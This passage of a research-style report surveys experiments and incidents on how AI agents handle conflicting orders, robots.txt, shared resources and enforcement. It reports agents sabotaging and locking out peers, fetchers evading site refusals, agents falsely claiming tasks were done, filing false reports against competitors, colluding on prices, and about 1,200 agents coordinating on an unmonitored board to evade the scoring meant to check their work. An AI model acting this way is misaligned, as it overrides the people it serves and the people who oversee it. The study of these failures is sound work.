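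Those agents had the same goal, unlike the three copies of Claude described earlier, which were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language and so couldn't all succeed. Anthropic sorted the 120 runs with each model into four groups: runs that ended by force, where one agent shut the others out; by passivity, where all but one refused to continue; by truce, where all three agreed on a way to stop; and runs that never settled.

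Of the Mythos 5 runs, 98% ended in a truce, and force, passivity and unsettled conflicts together made up the other 2%. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs usually ended in force or unsettled conflicts, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

Agents made peace when they realised that the others had conflicting orders and weren't simply hostile. They left apologies in the project's files, removed their sabotage and asked for a person to step in. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for.

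This kind of truce protects the codebase but may not suit the people who instructed the agents. Two of the three agents abandoned their instructions, and a user who returned four hours later might have preferred to hear about the conflict when it began. Someone with authority over the project could have settled it by choosing a language.

Because all three agents had the same oversight, the experiment isolates the effect of conflicting orders. If one agent had needed permission to lock out the others or to accept a truce, it might have caused less damage but also lost control of the code while it waited. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with the same model and orders but requiring only one agent to ask a person before taking either step.

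## Do the web's voluntary rules hold when some agents ignore them?

A website normally sends its pages to any program that requests them. Since 1994, site owners have used a text file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages they may fetch. The file lists visitors by name and the parts of the site each should avoid. *Robotcop*, a post by Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, gives the example of a news site that uses the file to tell OpenAI's GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, among others, not to fetch any of its pages.

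A robots.txt file can't block a visiting program. The program has to request the file, find the rules that apply and then follow them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published a formal version of the protocol in 2022, but compliance is still voluntary.

For most of its history, robots.txt mainly concerned crawlers, programs that work through the web page by page to build a search index. A few search companies ran the crawlers that mattered most to site owners, and those crawlers identified themselves. Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* explains that Google's and Bing's crawlers comply because the search companies' business depends on trust. A search company returns to the same sites year after year, so if it ignored a site's rules, the site could recognise and block its crawler. Sites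 also benefited from letting crawlers in, because search engines sent them visitors.

AI assistants give sites less in return because they read the page and answer the question themselves, which leaves the user little reason to visit. This kind of crawling, triggered by a user's action, grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, according to network data cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for agents.

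### How often AI visitors obey the file

TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge for AI access, tracks how often AI bots request pages that robots.txt disallows. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26% of AI bot requests were for such pages in the second quarter of 2025, about four times its earlier figure. The share was 30% by the fourth quarter, according to Digiday.

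The bots may be no less compliant than before. Suppose a bot never reads robots.txt and visits 100 sites equally often. If the number of sites that disallow it rises from 10 to 30, the share of its requests that break the rules rises from 10% to 30%, though its behavior hasn't changed. Site owners had been adding such rules quickly. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposed replacement for robots.txt, cites a study of text collections used to train AI. The study found that between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers went from almost none to covering more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

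PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports TollBit's figures for the first half of 2026. They cover page fetchers, which load a page when somebody asks an assistant a question. About 15% of those identified on European sites reached pages that the sites had disallowed. The earlier 30% measured something different, so the lower figure doesn't show an improvement. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named them. Other fetchers may look better only because few sites have named them. For example, 9% of European sites disallowed Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

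Researchers can avoid some of these problems by running the websites themselves. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) recorded traffic to 36 sites for 40 days and tested how bots responded to different versions of robots.txt. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. The first result makes sense if compliance depends on how much access a bot would lose, since it loses more when a site closes every page than when it closes a few.

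In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up two websites and asked AI services questions about the sites' pages between September and November 2026. Each page's address included a tag for the service being tested, so the researchers could tell which service had sent a request even if it hid its name. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's fetcher never requested the file, and the researchers found no request they could attribute to xAI, the developer of Grok. They also tested ten consumer apps, and only one clearly read the file first.

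Both test sites allowed every visitor, so the experiment shows which fetchers check the rules but doesn't test whether they would obey a refusal. Still, a fetcher that never reads the file can't follow its rules unless the company running it learns them some other way.

xAI's fetcher was also hard to recognise. It identified itself as an ordinary browser and sent a median of six requests per question, from 7,774 addresses in total. Chen and colleagues checked 100 of its requests by hand and found that 62 came through internet or phone providers, as a home user's would, and the rest through hosting companies. A site that wanted to refuse this fetcher couldn't do so by name and would struggle to do so by address.

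A service that follows one of the web's conventions may ignore another. An overloaded server can send a Retry-After message stating how long visitors should wait before trying again. None of the three services, including Anthropic's, waited the requested ten seconds and then tried again. All three also largely ignored instructions about how long they could reuse a saved page. Partway through the study, however, Anthropic's fetcher began fetching new copies of test pages marked "no-store", which forbids keeping a copy. A company can evidently start following such a rule without new technology.

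### Whether an assistant may browse as its user

OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person asked for the page. Perplexity, which runs a competing AI search engine, says much the same about its own fetcher. Anthropic, by contrast, says all three of its bots respect robots.txt, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*.

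The exemption has some basis. Nobody expects a person's browser to consult robots.txt, and the 2022 standard sets rules for crawlers and doesn't mention fetches triggered by a user. But a browser shows the page, with its advertisements, to the person who asked for it, while an assistant passes it to software. Chen and colleagues also found that OpenAI reused a fetched page for about 30 minutes to answer questions from other accounts, so one person's request can serve many people. That makes the fetcher less like a browser and more like the search engines that robots.txt was meant for.

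In August 2025, Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity of getting around websites' refusals to be crawled. Cloudflare had set up new websites that disallowed all bots, then asked Perplexity about them and received detailed answers. It reported that when sites refused Perplexity's declared crawler, other requests arrived from changing networks, identified as coming from a browser. Perplexity replied that its assistant fetches pages only to answer users' questions and doesn't keep them to train models. It also said that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it traffic from BrowserBase, a separate company that runs browsers for AI agents.

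The second part of that reply is a factual claim about who sent the requests, and outsiders can't easily check it because a browser's name doesn't show who is using it. The first part wouldn't explain a disguise, because an assistant entitled to fetch a page for a user could do so under its own name, although the site might then block it.

In the same test, Cloudflare found that ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped when a site refused it. Four months later, on 9 December 2025, OpenAI removed from its documentation the statement that ChatGPT-User complies with robots.txt. In March 2026, Google listed a new fetcher for its agents and said that fetchers of this kind generally ignore robots.txt. A norm would break down this way if each company complied only while enough of its rivals did, but we can't tell from the sequence alone whether rivals' behaviour was the reason. Anthropic has so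 far kept to the rule.

Complying with sites' rules puts Anthropic's users at a disadvantage. If a site disallows both Anthropic's and OpenAI's fetchers, someone using Claude can't get an answer based on its pages, while someone using ChatGPT may.

These are also choices that companies have made and published. If a company built an agent to skip robots.txt, the agent would do so even if its owner watched every step, so closer supervision of individual agents wouldn't restore compliance.

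### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity also makes a browser called Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms. Amazon argued that this violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

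Amazon said Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's, and Perplexity disagreed. In March 2026, a district court found that Amazon would probably win on this point and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out while the case continued. Perplexity appealed, arguing that Amazon wanted to suppress competition, promote its own AI tools and show customers more advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

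On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions on where to go next. EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon’s Court Order Was Waiting On* reports that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Because of this design, the court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the help of a tool, much as with an ordinary browser.

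Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision would take away website owners' control over their sites. The court left the decision in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The ruling settled only the temporary order, not the lawsuit.

*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes further than the court did in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. Retail Insight Network notes that the judges limited the ruling to the facts before them and left open whether agents' makers might be liable under other laws. The court's reasoning may not cover fetchers such as ChatGPT-User, which contact websites from a company's own servers instead of the user's computer. The ruling also doesn't stop Amazon from trying to block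 agents by technical means.

The court didn't have to decide who is responsible for overseeing the assistant. If the user is the one who enters the site, the user may also be responsible for what the assistant does there. But the assistant's instructions come from Perplexity's servers, and a user who leaves it to shop alone may not see them.

### Blocking agents and checking their signatures

A site that can't rely on robots.txt can refuse to send its pages to crawlers. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, tested services that filter traffic before it reaches a website. The services protected sites from AI crawlers better than robots.txt did, but they had limitations.

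Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked AI agents and training crawlers from pages with advertisements on websites new to its network. It still allows search crawlers. Owners can change these settings, but the defaults matter because more than a fifth of web domains use Cloudflare.

Blocking can also reduce a site's own traffic. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that used robots.txt to block AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Like disclosure rules in open-source projects, blocking can also penalize honest agents, because a filter most easily catches agents that give their names. A name doesn't prove an agent's identity, since any program can call itself ChatGPT-User.

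Web Bot Auth is a proposed way to prove who sent a request, and the IETF has been drafting a standard for it in 2026. The agent's operator creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a known web address. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the signature covers details such as the site's name and an expiry time. The site checks the signature against the published key. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key, and the expiry time limits how long anyone could reuse an intercepted signature.

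A signature identifies the operator, so the site can hold past behaviour against it, as sites once did with search companies. It doesn't show that anyone supervises the agent or that the agent will follow the site's rules.

Operators also need a reason to sign their agents' requests. If 40 of every 100 sites refuse any agent that identifies itself, a signed agent can read only 60. An agent that imitates a human visitor can read more than 60 unless sites detect it at least 40% of the time. Signing would be more attractive if sites detected imitators more often, or if they refused only the agents that misbehave. A site can't refuse every unsigned request without also turning away human visitors, who don't sign theirs.

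When one company's agent runs on another's infrastructure, as Perplexity said of the BrowserBase traffic, the site may recognise the infrastructure company without knowing whose agent is visiting. Cloudflare proposes that intermediaries pass on the operator's name and say what the operator will do with the content. It warns that a company caught abusing this would lose its trusted status across Cloudflare's whole network.

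### Agents that can't tell whose orders count

Agents face the same problem when strangers contact them, because a displayed name doesn't prove who is giving an instruction. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents of Chaos* with six OpenClaw agents. Each had an owner, an email account, its own virtual computer and access to Discord, a group chat service. The agents could run any command on their computers and edit their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to them, often trying to trick or break them.

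The study describes eleven cases of failure, and several began with confusion about authority. Agents followed instructions from people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and could be fooled by someone posing as the owner. Some also passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In another case, an agent was supposed to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email program and never reliably checked that the secret was gone.

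In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. An owner who reads only the agent's reports could approve work that never happened. To catch the error, the owner would have to look at the computer itself.

Agents also behaved safely in five other cases. One recognised that a message broadcast to the agents was an attempt to make them break their rules. Agents refused to help forge emails or to tamper with data by editing files directly, and they resisted attempts to manipulate them. They also coordinated their response to suspicious requests to see their configuration files. Agents that share a chat channel can therefore spread caution as well as bad habits.

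The study looked for weaknesses and didn't measure how common they were, so we can't infer from its eleven failures and five successes how often such agents fail. It also had no comparison group of agents that needed approval. The agents had more freedom than they used. People started most of their actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act alone. Bugs in the scheduling software may partly explain this. The failures came from agents with very broad permissions and many people around them, some of whom noticed problems and stepped in. An agent left alone for days might do worse, or it might meet fewer people trying to trick it.

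Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit but meant only for AI agents, had a much larger mixed population. Shapira and colleagues cite 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. The number of independent agents may be much smaller, because one owner can register several and an account doesn't show whether a person told the agent what to write. Without knowing who controlled each account, researchers can't treat Moltbook as a record of how unsupervised agents behave among themselves.

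Real companies can be affected too. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was running with reduced monitoring affected an outside company, Hugging Face.

### A shared queue with no rules

A shared system can fail even if no agent deceives anyone or breaks a rule. In one experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system that could handle only limited traffic. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

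Suppose ten agents share a queue that picks requests at random. If each sends one request a second, each gets a tenth of the places. If one agent switches to 30 requests a second, it gets 30 of every 39 places, or 77%, and the others get less than 3% each. The others then have a strong reason to do the same. Once all ten send 30 requests a second, each is back to a tenth of the places, but the system has to handle 30 times as many requests. If handling them uses up capacity that the jobs need, every agent ends up with less.

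Human users might gradually start flooding a system, and some might never think of it. Copies of one model tend to act alike, so they may all start at about the same time.

The experiment shows what can happen when a shared system has no rule for taking turns. It can't show that loosely supervised agents caused the flood, because it didn't mix different kinds of oversight. The web has a rule for taking turns, the Retry-After header, but none of the three services that Chen and colleagues tested waited for the time it specified.

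Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on how to take turns, though it expects the result to depend on the model and its instructions. Any agent that ignored the agreement would also get most of the places, as in the example. The system's owner could prevent this by limiting how many requests it counts from each agent, as long as one operator can't pose as many agents.

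## What happens in experiments that mix compliant and non-compliant AI agents?

In 2026, several research groups ran simulated markets of language-model agents and varied the share of rule-breakers. Researchers can't do this on the real web, where they don't control what share of visitors obey robots.txt. The groups mostly made agents non-compliant by training them on harmful material or telling them to be selfish, so their experiments show how such agents affect a group, but not whether loose supervision would produce them.

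### False reports against competitors

Ye and Steinhardt tested enforcement in three simulated settings: marketing agents competing for social media users' votes, chatbots competing to give the answer users preferred, and fishing companies sharing a lake they could deplete. Each setting had rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising standards, and agents could report one another for breaking them. Under the simplest rule, any report removed the reported agent, which earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

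Half the agents in each population were non-compliant. To create them, the researchers trained a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. They trained the compliant half on the same amount of good advice and secure code. Both halves had instructions to follow the rules.

The badly trained agents broke the rules far more often. In the marketing and chatbot settings, they also filed a much larger share of false reports, and some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor. Because of these false reports, the simple rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Newcomers who reported nothing, as in the earlier example of thinner enforcement, would have done less damage.

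In the fishing setting, the same agents reported mostly real violations. A company that overfishes leaves less for everyone, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it. In the other two settings, a selfish agent gained from removing any competitor, whether or not that competitor had broken a rule.

The type of bad agent mattered too. When Ye and Steinhardt instead told ordinary agents to win at all costs, those agents filed false reports in the fishing setting as well, and most of the agent population was gone within three rounds. Varying the population from 16 to 64 agents in the marketing and chatbot settings made no clear difference. But half the agents were always bad, so the experiment can't show how few bad agents it takes to make reporting useless.

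### Reliability scores and escalating penalties

One fix is to check reports before acting on them. Ye and Steinhardt had a small language model compare each reported agent's recent actions with the rules. This separated good agents from bad ones better than the simple rule did in all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. But the model had to check every report, and an agent whose false report failed the check could file another in the next round without penalty.

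Removing any agent whose report failed the check discouraged false reports, but it penalized honest mistakes as harshly as deliberate abuse. In the chatbot setting with badly trained agents, this rule did worse than removing agents at random.

A reliability score avoids this by limiting an agent's influence instead of removing it. If the checker has confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f of them, its score is (2 + v)/(3 + v + f). A new agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a suspicion total for the target, and the system runs a check only when the total reaches 2/3. A newcomer can therefore trigger a check alone, but after one rejected report its score falls to 1/2, and it needs another agent's support to trigger one.

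An agent can still game this score by mixing true reports with false ones. After 20 of each, its score is 22/43, or 0.51, so its reports still carry considerable weight. Counting each false report three times would lower the score to 0.27, but the score would never fall below 0.25 if the agent kept filing equal numbers of each.

Escalating penalties remove that floor. The first false report counts three times, the second six times, the third nine times, and so on. The agent with 20 reports of each kind now has a score of 0.03. An honest agent's score falls only to 1/3 after one mistake, and two such agents together can still trigger a check.

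The table shows how well each rule separated badly trained agents from good ones. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than chance.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

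Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, but no rule came first in all of them. When the researchers explicitly told chatbot agents to use reports as a weapon, removing false reporters scored 6.83 and escalating penalties scored 1.83. A platform that knew it faced this kind of abuse might prefer removal. The results also depend on the checker, which a more capable agent might learn to fool. And a reliability score works only if agents keep the same identity, because an agent that could return under a new name would start again at 2/3.

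### Sellers that change their names

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested that kind of evasion in a simulated used-car market. Twelve seller accounts offered cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest principal controlled none, three, six or nine of the accounts and used them to sell poor cars described as better ones. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase. When fewer than 30% of an account's recent ratings were positive, the principal replaced it with a new account that started at 80%.

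When the dishonest principal ran three fake seller accounts, it took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it took between 10% and 17%, depending on which model the buyers used. That is far below its share of accounts, because buyers declined many suspicious cars. Bids fell from about ten a round to six. Akerlof's model predicts a fall, although part of it may be because only three honest sellers were left.

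Honest sellers had almost perfect ratings, while the fake ones averaged 40% to 50%. Ordinary buyers rarely used this difference systematically. The researchers then told buyers to compare each price with the claimed quality, consider the seller's rating and look for patterns across listings. When there were six fake sellers and the buyers used Gemini 3 Flash, these instructions cut the fake sellers' share of revenue by roughly 30%, and buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. The sellers were no more honest than before, so making buyers more careful can restore some trust in a market.

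### Restraint in a price war

The same researchers also tested whether a few restrained firms could stop a price war. Five firms sold an identical product for a simulated year, and each customer bought from the cheapest firm they could see. Any firm that ran out of cash closed for good. The researchers told none, one, three or all five of the firms to keep their prices above cost and not to follow competitors' price cuts. They also varied how many firms each customer could see, from one to three to all five.

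Restraint worked when each customer saw only one firm. With three restrained firms, 20% of firms running on Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, compared with 13% on either GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

When each customer compared three firms, the model mattered more than the instructions. With no restrained firms, 87% of Gemini firms and 67% of GPT firms went bankrupt, but none of the Claude firms did. With three restrained firms out of five, more than 80% of firms in the Gemini and GPT markets still went bankrupt. Gemini bankruptcies fell to 7% only when all five firms held their prices. Each figure covers only 15 firms, so small differences mean little.

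When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms failed with every model tested, even though all five had instructions to hold their prices. The cheapest firm made every sale, so a firm that charged even a cent more sold nothing. Each firm started with $500 and paid $2 in overheads plus 5% of its cash each day, so a firm with no sales would last about 50 days. A rule against selling below cost doesn't determine which firm gets the customers. A real firm with lower fixed costs could wait longer for its competitors to raise their prices.

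The failures hurt customers too. In the unrestrained Gemini and GPT markets where customers compared three firms, final prices averaged about 3.4 and 3.7 times cost, compared with 1.9 times in the stable Claude market. But agents can also take restraint too far and coordinate on prices. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran with three to eight agents, those with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without any direct channel still matched one another's public prices to the penny.

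Karten and colleagues also trained a small model to act as a restrained firm. When it took part, 68% of the ordinary firms competing with it survived, compared with none before the training. The ordinary firms therefore benefited from restraint they didn't practise themselves.

### How many defectors a group can absorb

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a public goods game, in which each player does better by contributing less but everyone does better if all contribute. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among all five. If they all contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If one keeps its 20 tokens while the others contribute theirs, it ends with 45.6 and the others with 25.6 each.

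In one experiment, a Qwen Plus agent was grouped with four Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. The agents could exchange messages, and there was no manager to punish anyone. They contributed to the pool in 199 of 200 individual decisions, a cooperation rate of 99.5%. In groups made up only of Qwen agents that couldn't communicate, no agent contributed.

In mixed groups with two defectors, Qwen and Grok 3, and no manager, both defectors' contributions drifted towards zero by the twentieth round. The other three agents mostly kept contributing, so the groups didn't collapse, and overall cooperation was between 80.5% and 90%. This measure counts any contribution above zero as cooperation, so an agent that gives one token scores the same as one that gives 20.

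Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group can contain the effects of one defector but not two. In their other groups, though, which models made up the group seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of defectors. Cooperation was 85.5% when Qwen was the only defector among four different models, and 99.5% in a similar group where Grok was the only defector. The researchers ran each of these groups only twice, so even this pattern is uncertain.

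Larger groups can be more fragile. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested groups of 4 to 256 agents. They had a model write a strategy once and turn it into a program, instead of asking it what to do in every round. They asked for either a "collective" strategy, which puts the group first, or a "selfish" one, and then mixed the two in different proportions.

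In the public goods game, the group's total earnings collapsed when the share of collective strategies fell to about 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, because Gemini's selfish strategies still cooperated fairly often. In another game, at least half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster. Groups did well in that game when the share of collective strategies was at least about 40% for Claude, 45% for GPT and 50% for Gemini.

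Willis and colleagues then let 512 simulated users copy the model and attitude of others who earned more. The table shows the results, with earnings scaled from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Earnings, groups of 4 | Earnings, groups of 64 | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
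| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Group size matters partly because an agent's contribution affects its own payoff less in a larger group. In the public goods game, an agent gets back half of what it contributes in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of collective agents, which then earn more than most other agents and attract imitators. If half the population is collective, about one in 16 random groups of four is entirely collective, but a group of 64 almost never is.

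A norm could plausibly fail this way in a real market, since principals may copy whatever instructions seem to earn the most. But the agents were anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't refuse to deal with known cheats or build a reputation. The results probably exaggerate how quickly cooperation would disappear where agents can do both.

### Small groups that change a convention

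Some experiments test how many committed agents it takes to change what the others do. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents try to choose the same word, with each agent remembering its recent encounters. Once the population had settled on one word, the researchers added committed agents that always used another. They estimated the results for large populations with a mathematical model they had checked against simulations.

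In a population running a DeepSeek model, 3% committed agents could replace one word with another, but changing it back would take more than 63%. For some pairs of words, the population switched with no committed agents, and for others no number was enough. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) had found a similarly wide range of thresholds, from 2% with one Llama model to 67% with another. In theoretical models, the tipping point is usually between 10% and 40%, and in an experiment with people it was 25%.

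Flint and colleagues found that a small group can also bring about an otherwise impossible change in two steps, by first moving the population to an intermediate word that is easy to introduce and then to the group's target word. However, fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate word required less total commitment than the direct change.

### Why the thresholds differ

The 3% threshold for changing a word can't be carried over to a rule against cheating. In the word game, every agent gains by matching the others, so none is tempted to break a shared convention. In a public goods game, an agent gains by contributing less even when everyone else cooperates. The custom of letting a price stand over a weekend combines both incentives. Traders benefit from knowing how long an offer lasts, but a seller who receives a better offer is tempted to break the custom.

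Models also favour some options over others before anyone tries to influence them. These preferences may explain why a few agents can change a convention in one direction while a majority can't reverse it, and why the same market was stable with Claude but not with Gemini. They also make any single figure for "AI agents" misleading.

Who meets whom can also matter. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites work in which the share of a population needed to overturn a convention depended on how groups met. It also warns that simulations using language models are still unreliable because the models behave inconsistently. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), researchers placed committed agents among the best-connected members of a network, among the least connected, or at random. They defined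 the threshold as the smallest share of committed agents that changed the convention in at least half of the runs. A market operator might want a threshold based on a much lower chance of failure.

Some populations may have no tipping point. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) found that one population of 12 agents changed gradually as the share of committed agents grew, and moved back towards its earlier behaviour after the committed agents left.

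Most of these experiments also measure only behaviour, but in Bicchieri's account, norms depend on what people expect of one another. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) asked 12 agents after each round what members typically contribute and what they ought to contribute. Expectations recovered faster than behaviour after the researchers disrupted the group with adversarial agents. A group that has stopped cooperating may therefore still share a view of what its members should do, which could make the norm easier to restore.

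The agents saw their answers again before the next round, and asking the questions raised average contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10, depending on the model. Some of the shared expectations may therefore come from the questioning itself.

### A market where restraint won

Non-compliant agents can do worse than compliant ones. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten agents, each running on a different model, competed for popularity by choosing memes to post in online communities. Some memes were harmful, such as those that used slurs or made false claims about a public figure. The three agents that chose harmful memes least often (between 21.7% and 23.3% of the time) took the top three places. The two that chose them most often (87.5% and 91.7%) took the bottom two places, and the winner earned more than twice as much as the last-placed agent.

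The pattern was less consistent among the mid-ranked models. Mistral Large chose harmful memes half the time and came fourth, just ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, which chose them 29% of the time. The ten models also differed in other ways, such as how well they understood the events behind the memes, so choosing fewer harmful memes may not be why the best ones won.

Sakib and colleagues designed the market so that harmful memes earned less on average. These memes could become very popular, but moderators might remove them. The agents knew about the risk of removal but not the exact odds. Nine of the ten agents would have earned more if each of their harmful memes had earned what their good memes earned on average. The experiment therefore shows that careful agents can beat reckless ones when a platform makes recklessness unprofitable, but that many agents will still be reckless.

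Removing harmful memes did not clearly deter agents from posting more. Agents chose a harmful meme 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% of the time after a round without a removal. Sakib and colleagues see this as a failure of deterrence, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because agents that post more harmful memes also have more of them removed. If one agent posted harmful memes 90% of the time, another did so 20% of the time, and moderators removed 30% of harmful posts, the harmful share would be 77% after a removal and 51% otherwise, even if neither agent ever changed its behaviour. To test deterrence, researchers would need to compare each agent's choices after a removal with that same agent's choices after other rounds.

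Pressure from a principal may undo some of the market's discipline. In separate tests of single agents, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.8 percentage points, in a high-pressure version that threatened to eliminate agents that missed an earnings target. The threat of elimination had a much larger effect than a higher target alone.

### Whether agents notice a liar

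Many of these safeguards require agents to recognise dishonesty. Anthropic tested this by having a Claude agent make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and because the scouts' reports overlapped, the agent could catch the liar by comparing its reports with the others. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable.

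Newer models generally did better. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even as the scout lied more, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell as low as 62%. Because the agents had no warning, the test doesn't show how well they would do if a principal told them to be suspicious. The improvement in the used-car market suggests that such instructions could help.

Distrusting everyone also causes problems. In another Anthropic experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had information the others lacked. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, even though a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. If one agent correctly reports that a trusted seller has started cheating,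 a group like these may well ignore it.

### Experiments that change oversight itself

A few experiments vary monitoring or punishment. Seyedin and colleagues studied mixed groups with and without an elected manager, who could see every contribution and spend tokens to reward or punish. All six combinations of models cooperated 99% to 100% of the time with a manager, compared with 80.5% to 99.5% without one. The agents could send messages in both versions, so the manager is a likely reason for the difference.

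Another comparison is less convincing. Cooperation in groups of Grok agents rose from 16% without a manager to 100% with one, but the agents with a manager could also send messages. In a different test, messages alone had raised Grok's cooperation to 95%. In groups of Qwen agents, cooperation was 62% with messages alone and 56% to 76% with both messages and a manager, depending on how the manager was chosen.

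Whether the manager punished agents publicly or anonymously also made a small difference. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke a promise about their contributions when everyone could see who had been punished and why. When punishment was anonymous, they broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of their promises. Qwen broke about 21% either way, so making violations visible isn't enough to deter every agent.

Withdrawing punishment can also weaken cooperation. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) simulated ten agents sharing a resource, and cooperation faded after they switched off punishment partway through. These agents followed simple programmed rules and weren't language models. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which language-model agents could choose between a group that punished free-riders and one that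 didn't. Models trained to reason step by step chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated. Real principals might also move their agents to the environments with the loosest rules.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) comes closest to varying the oversight of an individual agent. It tested how single agents responded to different enforcement levels, fines and instructions from managers. When a manager gave blanket authorisation, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and enforcement level. A human supervisor who approves of breaking the rule can therefore make an agent's conduct worse.

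Some models complied much more after learning that another company had been fined. Learning that another company had escaped an audit cut compliance by 41 percentage points for Nemotron and 28 for Grok, but did not significantly affect the other models. If agents in a shared market respond the same way, weak oversight of one company could make a second company's agents less compliant, even if oversight of the second company stays the same.

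*Norms at a Price* (2026) makes a related prediction. If agents follow rules only when they are likely to be caught, breaches should concentrate where observation is weakest. It cites the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which an independent investigation found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised, unmonitored message board. They did so partly to evade the scoring system they expected to check their work. The incident fits the prediction, but there was no comparison group of closely watched agents.

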